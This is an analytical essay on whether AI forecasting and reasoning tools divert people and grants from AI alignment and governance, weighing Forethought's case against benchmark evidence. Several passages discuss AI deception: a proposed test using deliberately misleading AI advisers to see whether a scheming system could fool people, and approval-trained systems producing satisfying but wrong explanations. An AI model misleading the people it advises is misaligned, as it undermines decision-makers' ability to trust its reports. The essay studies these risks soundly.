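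Funders may be shorter of staff time than of money. By one estimate, only a few dozen grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide, too few for the field's needs. Coefficient made 226 AI safety grants in 2025, averaging about $1.8 million. If grants under the reasoning call had averaged $500,000, giving away $8–10 million would have taken 16 to 20 grants. That is 2–2.5% of the $400 million total but 7–9% of the grants. Small grants to new projects may each need as much checking as large ones to established teams, so the tools could take up a larger share of grantmakers' time than of their budget. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the people who assessed forecasting proposals might not have been equally good at assessing alignment research.

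Coefficient has since reduced the separate budget. It stopped accepting proposals under the call on 7 February 2026 and announced on 25 February that it was winding the fund down. It kept evaluating the proposals it had already received but expected to fund fewer than planned. The fund was inactive by 30 March. Coefficient gave no reason in the notice. Abramovitch's post can't have caused the closure, because it came out afterwards.

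Key forecasting grants continue through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI, Coefficient's main fund for AI safety. *Coefficient Giving* (2026), a notice from CSDE, a research centre at the University of Washington, shows that Coefficient was still inviting applications in March for programmes and events on "AI for epistemics" and forecasting. Abramovitch welcomed the closure but expected Coefficient to make at least $5 million of forecasting grants in each of 2026 and 2027.

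The change makes displacement easier to see. When forecasting had its own fund, a critic had to guess whether that money would otherwise have gone to alignment. Now a forecasting team that applies to Navigating Transformative AI competes directly with alignment and governance teams. If its grant displaces theirs, the same staff have presumably compared the teams and preferred the forecasting one. The staff could be wrong, but they are less likely to have overlooked the alternative.

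Fees from customers, such as Elicit's subscriptions, could never have gone to alignment. The stipends from the Future of Life Foundation might have gone there, since the foundation justified its fellowship on AI for human reasoning by its possible effect on existential risk and could have justified alignment fellowships the same way. But the foundation is an incubator that chose this area partly because it thought many people had not yet taken the prospects seriously, so it might have preferred another neglected area to alignment.

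### How many people are involved?

The usual estimate is that about 1,100 full-time equivalents worked on AI safety in 2025. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online compilation, puts about 600 of them in technical safety and 500 in governance and policy.

These totals probably miss many people. They come from a list of organisations that someone compiled from web searches and an AI research assistant's suggestions, then checked on the organisations' websites. The list gives the Center for Human-Compatible AI ten people, but a researcher there estimated that it had about 18 working on technical safety. He added that many academics work on safety without belonging to a self-described safety organisation. The list also overcounts in places, for example by including Apart Research twice, once with ten people and once with forty. *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate from 80,000 Hours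 that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks.

The list also includes some of the people whose choices the critics question. Epoch AI appears in both halves, with 25 people under forecasting, and Forethought appears with eight. Anyone who treats the 1,100 as the field that reasoning tools take people from is therefore counting some advocates of those tools as part of that field.

No comparable count exists for people who build the tools, but grant spending allows a rough estimate. If one person-year costs $200,000 with overheads, the Forecasting Fund's 2025 grants paid for about 80 person-years. That is 7% of 1,100 people or under 3% of 3,000. Many of those 80 would be running tournaments or studying human forecasters rather than building tools, and the estimate omits engineers whose salaries come from customers or investors. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

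The foundation's twelve-week fellowship ran from 14 July to 3 October 2025. Every ten fellows together supplied 2.3 person-years of work and received $250,000 to $500,000 in stipends. Even a hundred fellows would have supplied 23 person-years, about 2% of the 1,100. The lasting effect depends on how many fellows stayed in the area. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, one of the organisers said that several projects from the 2025 group were continuing, in several cases with the foundation's support. The organisers were considering further fellowships but had not decided.

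### What career advisers recommend

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives advice on careers with a large social benefit, influences many people who might choose between building these tools and working on alignment. In September 2025 it published Qureshi (2025), *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. Qureshi could find only a handful of projects building AI tools for decisions, and she wanted perhaps a few hundred more people to work on them. She did not recommend the work as widely as more mature areas, where people have a better idea of what helps, and she advised anyone who took it up to be ready to change course if other needs became more pressing.

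*AI for societal decision making*, the post that announced the article, rates the area "Sometimes recommended" and says that readers might do even more good in one of 80,000 Hours' top priorities. A 2026 copy of the organisation's website lists AI-enhanced decision making under "emerging priorities", separately from core problems such as power-seeking AI and engineered pandemics.

This advice gives some reason to doubt that the tools are drawing away many people. An adviser offering an easy alternative to alignment would be unlikely to warn readers that the area is uncertain, has few jobs and suits people who can start their own projects. But this is one organisation's recommendation, and readers may not follow it. Qureshi also acknowledged that some researchers think more people should do this work than 80,000 Hours does. Forethought, for instance, has proposed that about 30% of the field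 work on AI applications.

At the 25% annual growth rate in *Safety Research & Resources*, AI safety adds about 275 people a year. If Qureshi's few hundred recruits all came from those newcomers, alignment and governance would miss roughly a year of growth. The two fields would lose nobody if the recruits came from software companies and government departments.

### Where would these people have gone?

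The recruits seem to include both people who might otherwise have worked on alignment and people who would have done something else. The Future of Life Foundation advertised its fellowship on LessWrong, where many readers already worry about AI and are more likely than most engineers to have considered alignment work. But in its job posting, *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship*, the foundation accepted applicants from anywhere in the world and sought professionals and entrepreneurs as well as people early in their careers. Some of them would presumably have started ordinary companies otherwise.

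Coefficient expected some of its best applicants to come from outside the field. Its call for proposals suggested that strong forecasting projects might come from experts in the weather, supply chains or financial risk, and strong reasoning projects from software developers or people who run fact-checking sites. Applicants did not need to have worked on catastrophic risks or to plan to do so. A $300,000 grant to a meteorologist building an AI forecaster might therefore have taken money from an alignment team without taking a researcher from it.

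People have moved in both directions between reasoning tools and AI safety. Stuhlmüller went from Ought to Elicit, though how much alignment lost depends on whether one counts Elicit's early work as alignment. Austin Chen moved the other way, from Manifold to founding Manifund, which gave $6 million to AI safety through 234 grants in 2025. Becker also left Manifold, to work on METR's studies. These three well-known founders and researchers can't represent everyone else, especially people who tried forecasting and quietly went back to their old jobs.

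Even if a toolmaker would have joined an alignment team, someone else may fill most of the gap. The loss to alignment and governance is roughly

loss = N × a × (1 − b)

N is the number of people working on the tools, a is the share of them who would otherwise have worked in alignment or governance, and b is the share of their lost work that replacements would do. These replacements play the same role for the group as the runner-up did for Ana.

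A team that loses a junior researcher to a forecasting company can probably find someone almost as good. Many AI safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and by one estimate 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish the technical fellowships in 2026. Senior researchers who can supervise others are scarce, and a team that loses one may leave the post empty or wait a year to fill it.

Suppose 80 people work on the tools. If half would have taken junior posts in alignment and replacements would do 90% of the work, the loss is 80 × 0.5 × 0.1, or four person-years, less than half a percent of 1,100. If 80% would have taken senior posts and replacements would do only 20% of the work, the loss is about 51 person-years, or nearly 5%. These inputs are invented, but there is a real shortage of senior staff, and it affects the result more than any plausible error in the headcount.

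Reasoning tools may also attract the people who are hardest to replace in alignment and governance. Qureshi wanted "particularly thoughtful and entrepreneurial people", and said the projects need good operations staff and product managers as well as engineers. AI safety organisations say they struggle to find experienced heads of operations, partly because most experienced candidates have little connection to the field. Governance could therefore lose more when an operations director who cares about AI risk joins a deliberation start-up than when a talented graduate joins a forecasting company. Critics would have a stronger case for displacement if they looked at hires like the operations director rather than at total spending.

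### What data would settle it?

Organisations that run fellowships for building these tools could find out fairly easily whether the tools draw people away from alignment and governance. They could ask each applicant about their current work and other offers, then ask a year later what they were doing. The most useful comparison would be between applicants who barely got in and those who barely missed, because they should be similar in ability and interests.

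Suppose a fellowship accepts 40 people and follows 40 others who narrowly missed a place. A year later, 24 of the fellows work on reasoning tools, compared with four of the others. Six fellows and 14 of the others work in alignment or governance. The fellowship has then led about 20 more people to work on reasoning tools, about eight of whom would otherwise have worked in alignment or governance. The other 12 would have been doing something else.

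By ordinary statistical methods, even with forty people in each group, the data in that example would fit a loss of anywhere from one to fifteen people. Four cohorts with the same pattern would narrow the range to between four and twelve people per cohort. Programmes could reach four cohorts sooner by sharing their results.

AI safety programmes normally publish what their participants do next. MATS, which trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in the field. A tools fellowship could publish the equivalent figure, but it would also need to compare its fellows with unsuccessful applicants. Otherwise it couldn't tell whether fellows ended up in alignment because of the programme or had always planned to work there.

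To measure b, researchers would also have to talk to the organisations that lost candidates. They could ask alignment and governance teams how often their first choice turned them down for a reasoning-tool project, how long the post then stayed empty, and how the person they eventually hired compared with the one who declined.

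## What is the case that these tools lower catastrophic risk?

If reasoning tools lower the risk by as much as alignment and governance work would, it matters much less whether they take people from that work. The fullest written case that the tools do comes from Forethought. Lukas Finnveden set out an early version in the 2024 essay that described "unforced errors". Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt extended it to other AI tools in 2025, and the group published further pieces in 2026. These papers come from a small circle of people who build on one another's work, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

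The argument has six steps. Proponents give reasons for some of them and little more than an opinion for others.

| Step | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Most of the risk comes from mistakes that powerful people would avoid if they saw the danger clearly | Asserted, as a personal probability |
| Tools will reach those people and change what they do | Argued, but with open doubts about adoption |
| Getting a tool a few months sooner can matter | Argued, with no estimate of how often it would |
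| The effects of early work last | Argued from history and analogy |
| Builders can improve AI's judgement without speeding up dangerous abilities as much | Argued for some tools, only suspected for others |
| Many more people should do this work now | Partly argued, with an admittedly rough number |

### Do catastrophes come from mistakes?

Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to unforced errors. He says his probability of a takeover would "more than halve" if he expected people to have well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. He also attributes most of the risk of human extinction to such errors, and strongly suspects that powerful people could stop the few who would want extinction.

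This is one researcher's judgement, and it could overstate what tools can do. Learning that leaders will understand the danger should lower anyone's estimate of the risk for two reasons. Understanding may prevent mistakes, and leaders are also more likely to understand in futures that are safer anyway, for example because small accidents gave an early warning. Only the first reason counts in favour of the tools.

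Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures of two kinds.

| Kind of future | Number | Leaders well informed in | Risk if they are | Risk if they aren't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small accidents come early | 40 | 36 | 5% | 10% |
| No early accidents | 60 | 4 | 35% | 40% |

The overall risk is 26%, and the average risk in the 40 futures with well-informed leaders is 8%. Someone who learned that leaders would be well informed should therefore cut their estimate by more than two-thirds. But a tool that informed the leaders in all 100 futures would lower the risk only from 26% to 23%. I deliberately chose lopsided figures. Finnveden may have allowed for the difference between learning that leaders will be well informed and making them so, but it probably accounts for part of his halving.

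Even if the whole effect is real, a single project can produce only a small share of it. Suppose the risk is 20% and would be 10% if leaders understood it. A project with a one in fifty chance of getting them to understand it lowers the risk by 0.2 percentage points, which is a great deal for a small team. If the chance is one in five thousand, the project lowers the risk by 0.002 points. The value of the work depends far more on the project's chance of success than on whether leaders' understanding would halve the risk or cut it by a third.

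### Would understanding the danger be enough?

Two companies can agree that a race is dangerous and still race. Suppose each chooses between racing to build advanced AI and waiting until it is safer. If only one races, it wins a prize worth 20 and the other gets nothing. If both race or both wait, each gets 10. Each company loses 100 if there is a catastrophe, which has a 2% chance of happening if both wait.

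| What the companies do | Payoffs if the risk is 10% with one racer and 12% with two | Payoffs if the risk is 15% with one racer and 18% with two |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 8 each | 8 each |
| One races | 10 for the racer, −10 for the other | 5 for the racer, −15 for the other |
| Both race | −2 each | −8 each |

At the lower risk, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, and each ends up with −2 when it could have had 8. More accurate forecasts wouldn't help them, because both already know the odds exactly.

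At the higher risk, a company does better by waiting if it expects the other to wait, and by racing if it expects the other to race. If the companies had believed the lower figures, an accurate forecast would give them a new reason to stop, but they would still need to trust each other. Better beliefs therefore help when people have underestimated a large danger, but only if they also have some way to make a deal.

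One of Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's three groups of tools is meant for coordination, including automated negotiation and systems that check whether parties are keeping to a treaty. In a podcast interview, Vaintrob described how these might work. In a negotiation, each party would give an AI delegate its preferences and limits on what to reveal. The delegates could try out a huge number of proposals before reporting back, whereas human negotiators can usually manage only a few rounds. To check a promise about computing power, one state could let a system that the other trusts see what its own data centre is doing. The system would report only whether the first state was keeping the agreement, and would then be reset to erase the rest.

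Both are sketches of possible tools, and Vaintrob admitted that officials are very hesitant to automate high-stakes decisions, sometimes for good reason. They also differ from most of the tools critics have in mind. A forecasting system can give a company an estimate of how dangerous the race is, and a deliberation tool may help the two sides draft a statement they both accept, but neither can show one company that the other has stopped.

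### Will anyone use the tools in time?

Finnveden suggests why AI forecasting should spread even though human forecasting didn't. He guesses that human forecasting is useful, but not enough for a newcomer who practises it to outdo an experienced professional who doesn't, and that professions change their habits slowly. AI developers already score their systems, so giving probabilities and tracking them would require little cultural change. He also expects AI to gain such large advantages over human experts that people will have strong reasons to switch.

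The argument reasonably explains why an organisation would buy accurate forecasts, but not why it would use them. Cultivate Labs' clients bought forecasts and then ignored the ones that would have embarrassed a manager. The strong reasons to switch will also come "eventually", which may be after the important decisions have been made.

Finnveden also describes an indirect route, in which a demonstration or benchmark leads governments and AI companies to expect good AI advice and prepare for it. He says this is much easier than improving long-term abilities directly, because demonstrations are easy to test and it matters little if the method is soon out of date or a richer company overtakes the team that built it. He is unsure whether such demonstrations would add much to people's general impression of how clever AI has become, and he favours the approach "only somewhat". A critic will notice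 that ease of measurement is part of the appeal, although Finnveden says so openly and explains why it is useful.

Vaintrob worried about adoption throughout her interview. She suggested improving the platforms that people already use. For example, a test could measure how much better informed people are after talking to an AI system, and companies might compete to pass it. She also suggested building tools for particular decision-makers who want help.

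One of the five tools proposed in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) shows how hard adoption can be. It would attach notes to misleading content anywhere on the internet, giving context that a large proportion of readers find helpful. Somebody could build this as a browser extension, but it would have little effect until many people installed it, and few would have reason to install it before then.

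The objection about speed is harder to answer. Some people who expect rapid progress think the gap between AI that could greatly improve institutions and AI that could cause a catastrophe may be under three years. Large institutions rarely change much in three years, even with help.

In a footnote, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that short timelines strengthen their case, because work on AI applications may be more promising than policy work if AI advances faster than governments can respond. This is convincing for a tool that an alignment researcher can start using next week. It is a weak argument for a forecasting tool for ministers, which is useless if they can't respond in time.

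Finnveden's proposal to start work inside AI companies avoids part of the problem, because a team that works alongside the people who decide on releases has fewer institutions to change. He expects those companies to have the best models when the most important decisions come, and he particularly wants their decisions to be well informed. His main doubt was whether the technology was good enough yet. He would work with governments later because he expected more friction with them, though he held this view weakly. Vaintrob thought that people looking back in ten years would especially regret starting late on anything that requires institutions to change.

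### What is a few months' head start worth?

In *Project ideas*, a January 2024 post, Finnveden argues that it is worth speeding up the analysis of problems AI could cause, because AI might become able to cause them before it becomes good at analysing them. He is replying to the view that questions such as how nations should handle a sudden acceleration in AI can wait until AI can help answer them, which he calls one of the best arguments against working on them today.

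A small speed-up can bring a protective tool into use before the danger it guards against, as Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out, but only when the two would have arrived close together. If the gap between them follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of two years, the tool is equally likely to come before or after the danger. Getting the tool three months sooner then reverses the order about 5% of the time, and getting it a year sooner does so about 19% of the time.

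Speeding up a tool can help even if it still arrives after the danger. If the tool would have come a year after the danger, getting it three months sooner cuts the period of exposure from twelve months to nine. Averaged over all the cases in this example, the three-month speed-up shortens exposure by about six weeks. Whether that is worth a team's effort depends on how much risk each week carries and on whether the tool protects anyone.

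The market may also build most of these tools without help. One reader of the 2025 paper expected this because politicians, executives and academics would all love better predictions, and companies would pay for negotiation tools to arrange mergers. The reader thought that people worried about catastrophe should concentrate on automating safety research, which has fewer customers. The paper's defenders replied that the aim was to get the tools sooner, and that the most useful versions might not be the most profitable. They added that the same reasoning would make work on automated safety research unnecessary, since the company leading the race has an obvious interest in it.

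That last reply doesn't show that the reader was wrong about forecasting, because the market could supply both kinds of work. Vaintrob's remark about customers is more useful. She expects the market to neglect tools that benefit the public or whose users have little to spend on technology, and she gives government officials and policymakers as examples. By that standard, a philanthropist has a better reason to pay for a system that answers a regulator's questions about AI than for one that predicts a company's sales.

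Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) lists three ways a builder's effort could be wasted: companies may already have taken the best opportunities, philanthropic money may displace commercial money that would have paid for the same thing, and automation may later make the work very easy to copy. The reply is that these effects can take a year or two to appear, and that builders can choose areas where the effects are weak, such as work that needs people's input or experiments on living things. Data that takes three years of human effort to collect will still take about three years when software takes almost no effort to write.

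### What would last beyond the next model?

Finnveden judges a project by asking whether more computing power would solve the problem by default, and whether industry already has strong reasons to put huge effort into it. The first question comes from the "bitter lesson", the observation that AI methods that exploit growing computing power tend to beat methods that rely on knowledge built in by people. He wouldn't prioritize making AI agents work for longer or navigate websites better, though both would help a forecaster, because companies will do that anyway.

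One project that he thinks passes is a system that writes forecasting questions and later works out the answers, which could produce an enormous supply of questions for testing and training. Another is "past-casting", in which a model that has seen only old data predicts events that have already happened, so that researchers can test long-range forecasts without waiting. This is difficult because someone may have edited an old news article to add information about later events. One research team dealt with this by allowing only a few websites whose dates it could trust, which cut its system off from most of the web.

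A scaffold of prompts around somebody else's model looks weak on the first of Finnveden's tests, though applying those tests to today's products is an inference. He expects future forecasting systems to move flexibly between kinds of evidence instead of following fixed steps. Forethought also prefers collecting good datasets to improving scaffolding for a particular model, since the scaffolding is likely to go out of date.

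Vaintrob replied that a temporary advantage can still be valuable. If AI is improving so fast that a month brings a large gain, getting a better treaty-negotiating tool a month early may matter even though the next model makes the work irrelevant. She recalled research by Epoch AI suggesting that improvements made around a finished model, such as better prompts and extra training on a particular task, could help as much as using 5 to 30 times as much computing power in the original training. This supports building tools just before they are needed. It gives less support to building a scaffold years in advance, unless the team also learns skills or collects data that it can reuse.

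The advice had changed by 2026, when Forethought wrote that the main obstacle two years earlier had been the quality of the underlying models, but was increasingly a lack of people building applications. It expected AI to take over much of that building, after which anyone with enough computing power could make strong tools quickly. The hard parts would then be getting people to trust the right tools and judging whether a tool was right in areas where its answers are hard to check.

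Forethought therefore recommended persuading companies, governments and large donors to care about such tools, collecting data that takes people a long time to produce, such as records of researchers' internal discussions, and creating ways for outsiders to audit the tools. If this is correct, the work that lasts is also the hardest to score. Someone who spends 2026 raising a forecaster's accuracy by a few points may be doing what Forethought expects AI to do cheaply soon.

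The remaining argument for starting early is that the first steps could set the direction. Finnveden calls his reasons for this less solid than his case that the subject is important. He argues that people today believe many false things for political and selfish reasons, and that better technology alone won't remove those motives. People who reason badly may also be unable to tell which methods would help them reason better. And it may be easier to win support for a truth-seeking method now, while each side expects it to confirm its beliefs, than after it has contradicted one side.

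He also says he can imagine AI companies working hard on forecasting and strategic advice, or concentrating almost entirely on technical research. He admits that he may be able to imagine both only because of his ignorance.

Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* (2026) gives historical examples of good and bad reasoning reinforcing itself. The Scientific Revolution made better methods easier to recognise and adopt, while cults cut members off from friends who might talk them out of their beliefs. AI adds another loop, since one model's output becomes training data for the next. These loops have normally been limited because keeping up a deception takes many willing people and because institutions adapt. AI could replace those people and change things faster than institutions can adapt.

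The examples show that these loops exist but not how strong they are. Suppose an early project improves public reasoning by one unit, which is then multiplied by a factor g each year. If g is 1.2, the improvement grows to about 2.5 units after five years. If g is 0.7, because the market catches up and people drift back to old habits, only about 0.17 of a unit remains. Proponents need g to be above 1, or close to it, and nobody has measured it for any reasoning tool. Forethought suggests in a footnote that runaway decline may be more likely than runaway improvement, which would make preventing bad tools more urgent than building good ones.

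### Does AI improve least where judgement matters most?

AI has advanced fastest in fields such as mathematics and coding, where a computer can check an answer at once. One critic on LessWrong complained that an AI system still couldn't be trusted to judge whether a paper in an unfamiliar field reached reasonable conclusions, and thought this ability was improving very slowly, if at all. The critic expected philosophy, long-term strategy and even economics to keep lagging behind. Those are the subjects on which leaders would most need advice about AI.

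Finnveden largely accepts the diagnosis. He says that building technology usually gives clearer feedback than understanding the world, suits precise mathematical models better, divides more easily into specialised parts and involves less politics. He hopes these differences will let people speed up understanding separately from technology, but they also explain why that will be hard.

In his plan for forecasting, feedback becomes scarcer as the events get further away. For predictions about tomorrow's newspaper, some AI systems could write questions, others could answer them, and others could read the next day's paper and mark the answers. For events up to a year away there would be less data, but researchers could have systems reason in different ways and see which ways did best. For events more than a year away, the outcomes would come too late to learn from, so people would have to judge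 the reasoning themselves, using what they had learned from the shorter forecasts.

Most questions about an AI catastrophe are of this last kind. The plan assumes that habits which work over six months, such as arguing from past cases, also work over ten years and for events without precedent. Finnveden would test part of this by asking one group to make AI advisers as subtly misleading as possible and checking whether the people being advised noticed. If they didn't, he would conclude that a scheming AI system could mislead people about long-range forecasts too. This would be a good test of manipulation, but it wouldn't show whether an honest system's forecasts for 2040 were accurate.

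Forethought is more worried about work where people can't say what a right answer looks like, such as clarifying a concept. Readers may like an explanation because it is satisfying, whether or not it is correct, so a system trained on their approval could become very good at producing explanations that are satisfying but wrong. Forecasting has less of this problem because outcomes eventually settle most questions, though Forethought notes that very long-range forecasts share it. Forethought says it has no clear picture of how to solve the problem.

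Finnveden's best answer is research on getting an AI system to report what it knows when people can't check its reports. A system trained to predict share prices might learn a lot about the world, but its developers would see only its predictions. He recommends work on scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise systems more capable than themselves, and on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get a model to report what it has learned even when nobody can reward it for honesty.

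Both are areas of technical alignment, as he acknowledges, so at this step the case for reasoning tools relies on the research that critics say the toolmakers are avoiding. An engineer who works on oversight to make AI advice trustworthy is hardly neglecting alignment, but this defense doesn't cover one who refines a search interface.

### Could the tools make things worse?

Work on better AI reasoning could bring dangerous AI closer. Forethought replies that a negotiation tool, for example, has little to do with the main causes of AI progress. Such a tool might speed up progress by attracting investment, or slow it down by drawing talented people away from other AI work, but either effect is likely to be small. Automating research in one field is different because the methods may carry over to other fields, and Forethought accepts that builders should count this as a drawback.

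Whether building a reasoning tool sooner lowers catastrophic risk depends on how much it also speeds up advanced AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that getting a tool one month sooner lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, and that getting advanced AI one month sooner raises it by 0.05 points because safety researchers have less time. Getting the tool six months sooner would then reduce the overall risk only if it brought advanced AI forward by less than 1.2 months, or about five weeks. A deliberation platform would easily meet this condition, but a system that made AI much better at open-ended reasoning in general might not.

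Builders can limit how much these tools advance general AI capabilities by choosing what to measure. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt say the ideal test is one on which a system can improve without improving at much else. Finnveden advises against working on how to train models on artificial data because it would be so useful for AI in general, even though long-range past-casting would need it. But some critics doubt that anyone can make AI wise about philosophy or strategy, where data is scarce, without also making it more capable in general. Defenders suggest collecting more examples of good judgement or combining several systems in a structured debate, though neither approach has yet been shown to be enough.

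The tools could also help people who want to deceive. Forethought points to propaganda states and to the sugar and tobacco lobbies as evidence that powerful people will try. If most people come to rely on a few AI systems for information, changing those systems could influence far more people than any newspaper. Forethought adds that a company could bias its system's advice without noticing if it trained the system partly on its own profits. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also warn that a small clique could use coordination tools to gain power, and that tools for making binding commitments could make threats more believable.

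The usual reply is that some tools help honest people more than liars. For example, a system that traces a claim back to its source is useful to readers, and a liar would find it hard to fake the whole trail. Finnveden also proposes comparing how well an AI system persuades people of true things with how well it persuades them of anything. In one evaluation he cites, models seemed significantly better at persuading people of the truth, but the result dates from 2024 and covered only one kind of persuasion.

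A tool can also do harm if people trust it too early. A mediocre fact-checker that became popular first could be hard to replace, especially if it recommended itself. Forethought argues that some tool will have this early advantage whatever happens, so careful people shouldn't leave others to build it. This is a good reason for a careful team to start, but every team is likely to think it is careful. Forethought also proposes letting outsiders inspect the tools, which is a better safeguard. It recognises that few organisations have both plenty of money and good incentives, and suggests that those with less money could publish evaluations, which may be cheaper than building rival tools.

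Proponents often mention that builders can act alone. Delaying a dangerous technology usually requires agreement from many companies or states, whereas anyone can speed up a useful one, and few people will object. Vaintrob acknowledged that if anyone can act alone, the most optimistic group decides whether a tool gets built. If ten independent teams each have a 10% chance of wrongly thinking that a tool would do more good than harm, the chance that at least one builds it is about 65%.

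### Who should work on it?

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that around 30% of people in the existential-risk field should focus on accelerating helpful AI applications now. They think the share could easily rise above half once such applications are important. The 30% covers tools for understanding the world, tools for coordination, and applications aimed at specific risks, such as automated alignment research, better information security and monitoring for dangerous pathogens. People sometimes quote it as if it applied only to reasoning tools.

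They don't say how the 30% should be divided. Applied to the roughly 1,100 people who work on AI safety, it would mean about 330 people. An even split between the groups would put about 110 of them on tools for understanding the world, not far above the 80 person-years that the Forecasting Fund's grants could have paid for in 2025. These figures are rough, because the existential-risk field is wider than AI safety and an even split is only a guess. Still, someone could accept the 30% and think that forecasting already had enough people, or reject it and want more people on fact-checking.

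Vaintrob called the 30% "just a loose number" and thought it would mean at least five times as many people as were then doing the work. The reader who expected the market to build most reasoning tools would have chosen about 5%, mainly for automating safety research. Part of the disagreement is about who counts, since the 30% could include an alignment researcher who writes a program to run her experiments.

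The paper justifies the size of the shift by arguing that AI will do a growing share of all work, so directing it well could achieve more than direct technical research, and that the field has explored this opportunity less than it deserves. The paper doesn't compare the expected results of any particular reasoning tool with those of any alignment project.

They openly give tractability as a reason, saying the work "seems more tractable than much other work" and that many people can contribute at once without competing for a few important positions, as they might in politics. Tractability is a fair reason only if the tractable problem is the one that matters. Fifty teams can build forecasting tools without competing, but if every tool needs the attention of the same few ministers and chief executives, the teams will compete for that attention.

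## Have such tools been shown to improve judgment or decisions?

AI forecasting systems now do about as well as excellent human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. In a trial with 991 participants, people forecast more accurately with a capable AI assistant. There is less evidence that such tools improve decisions. Companies that sell AI forecasts say customers use them to make decisions, but their accounts don't show what those customers would have decided without the forecasts.

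Results for forecasting tools don't transfer to tools for literature review or group deliberation. A system could estimate probabilities well and still miss half the studies a literature review needs. The Habermas Machine's good ratings show only that participants liked its statements.

### How accurate are AI forecasts?

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning that summer, Astral Codex Ten reported.

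Jeffrey Liang estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning system. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them. A contest this short involves a lot of luck, so his win doesn't prove that his system is better than theirs, but it does raise doubts about how much difference it makes to fund a team to build another accurate forecaster. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialised systems. If so, much of the benefit of a grant for better scaffolding is a head start of about half a year.

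The Cup is a loose comparison, because the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world. Metaculus runs a stricter one, in which a team of ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answers the same questions as the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reported that the Pros won by an average of 0.26 points per question. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens, the bots' score is

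100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

If the Pros give 70% to an event that then happens, bots that lose by 0.26 points gave it 69.8%. The last column of the table shows the same conversion for each round.

| Round | Bots' average score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? | Bots' equivalent, if the Pros say 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes | 62.5% |
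| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No | 69.8% |

The bots have clearly caught up a great deal since mid-2025, but the summer result doesn't prove that the two teams are equal. Given its p-value of 0.935, the data would fit anything from a lead of about six points for the Pros to about six for the bots. Individual Pros also took the top four places and six of the top ten.

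A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten. Combining forecasts helps most when the forecasters make different mistakes. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that a weaker forecaster whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more than a stronger one who duplicates them. Bots that rely on the same few models and news searches probably share many errors. An official who buys forecasts from three AI companies may therefore get much less than three independent opinions.

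The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* found superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points, about a year's progress, and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In July 2026, about four months before the central estimate, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had likely caught up.

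"Parity" here means that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) could not statistically distinguish the AI systems' accuracy from the superforecasters'. If the top system, from Cassi AI, were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a gap like the observed one about 41% of the time. For Google DeepMind's system, the figure is 14%, which is too high to establish that the superforecasters were better but gives little reason to think they weren't. FRI considers its results more consistent with parity than with AI outperforming the superforecasters. Its human forecasts date from 2024, so it has to extrapolate to compare them with current systems.

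### Better than what?

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected to the comparison because the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. Normally they discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. Randomised research has found that teams beat individuals. The company has an obvious interest in the result, but FRI accepts much of the criticism and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

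The more serious objection is that systems can copy market prices instead of forecasting. ForecastBench takes about half its question categories from data series such as share prices, and the rest from prediction markets. On the market questions, forecasters see the current price, so a system that returns it unchanged gets the market's score. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw.

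In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested how many forecasters had beaten market prices. ForecastBench had evaluated 527 forecasters by 11 August. Of those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 scored worse than the price. Because a few of 527 forecasters would look good by luck, Dominus allowed for the number of tests, and none then beat the price convincingly. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came close.

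*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a similar result. It compares a new forecasting method with leading systems on 400 past questions, and with a baseline that uses no language model, just the market price or, for data series, the historical frequency. Only the new method beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin. Testing their own method on past events gave the researchers some room to favor it, but they had no reason to make its rivals look no better than a simple baseline.

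An AI system that only matches a market price doesn't help an official, who can look up the price for free. It could help her most on questions that no market covers, which include most of what a regulator would want to know about a particular AI company. The market half of ForecastBench gives little information about how well a system would do on those questions, because a system can score well by relying on the price. The data-series half is a fairer test of independent forecasting, and 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on it by July, in FRI's preliminary results. But that half covers things like share prices and temperatures, which have long records to work from, unlike a new kind of accident.

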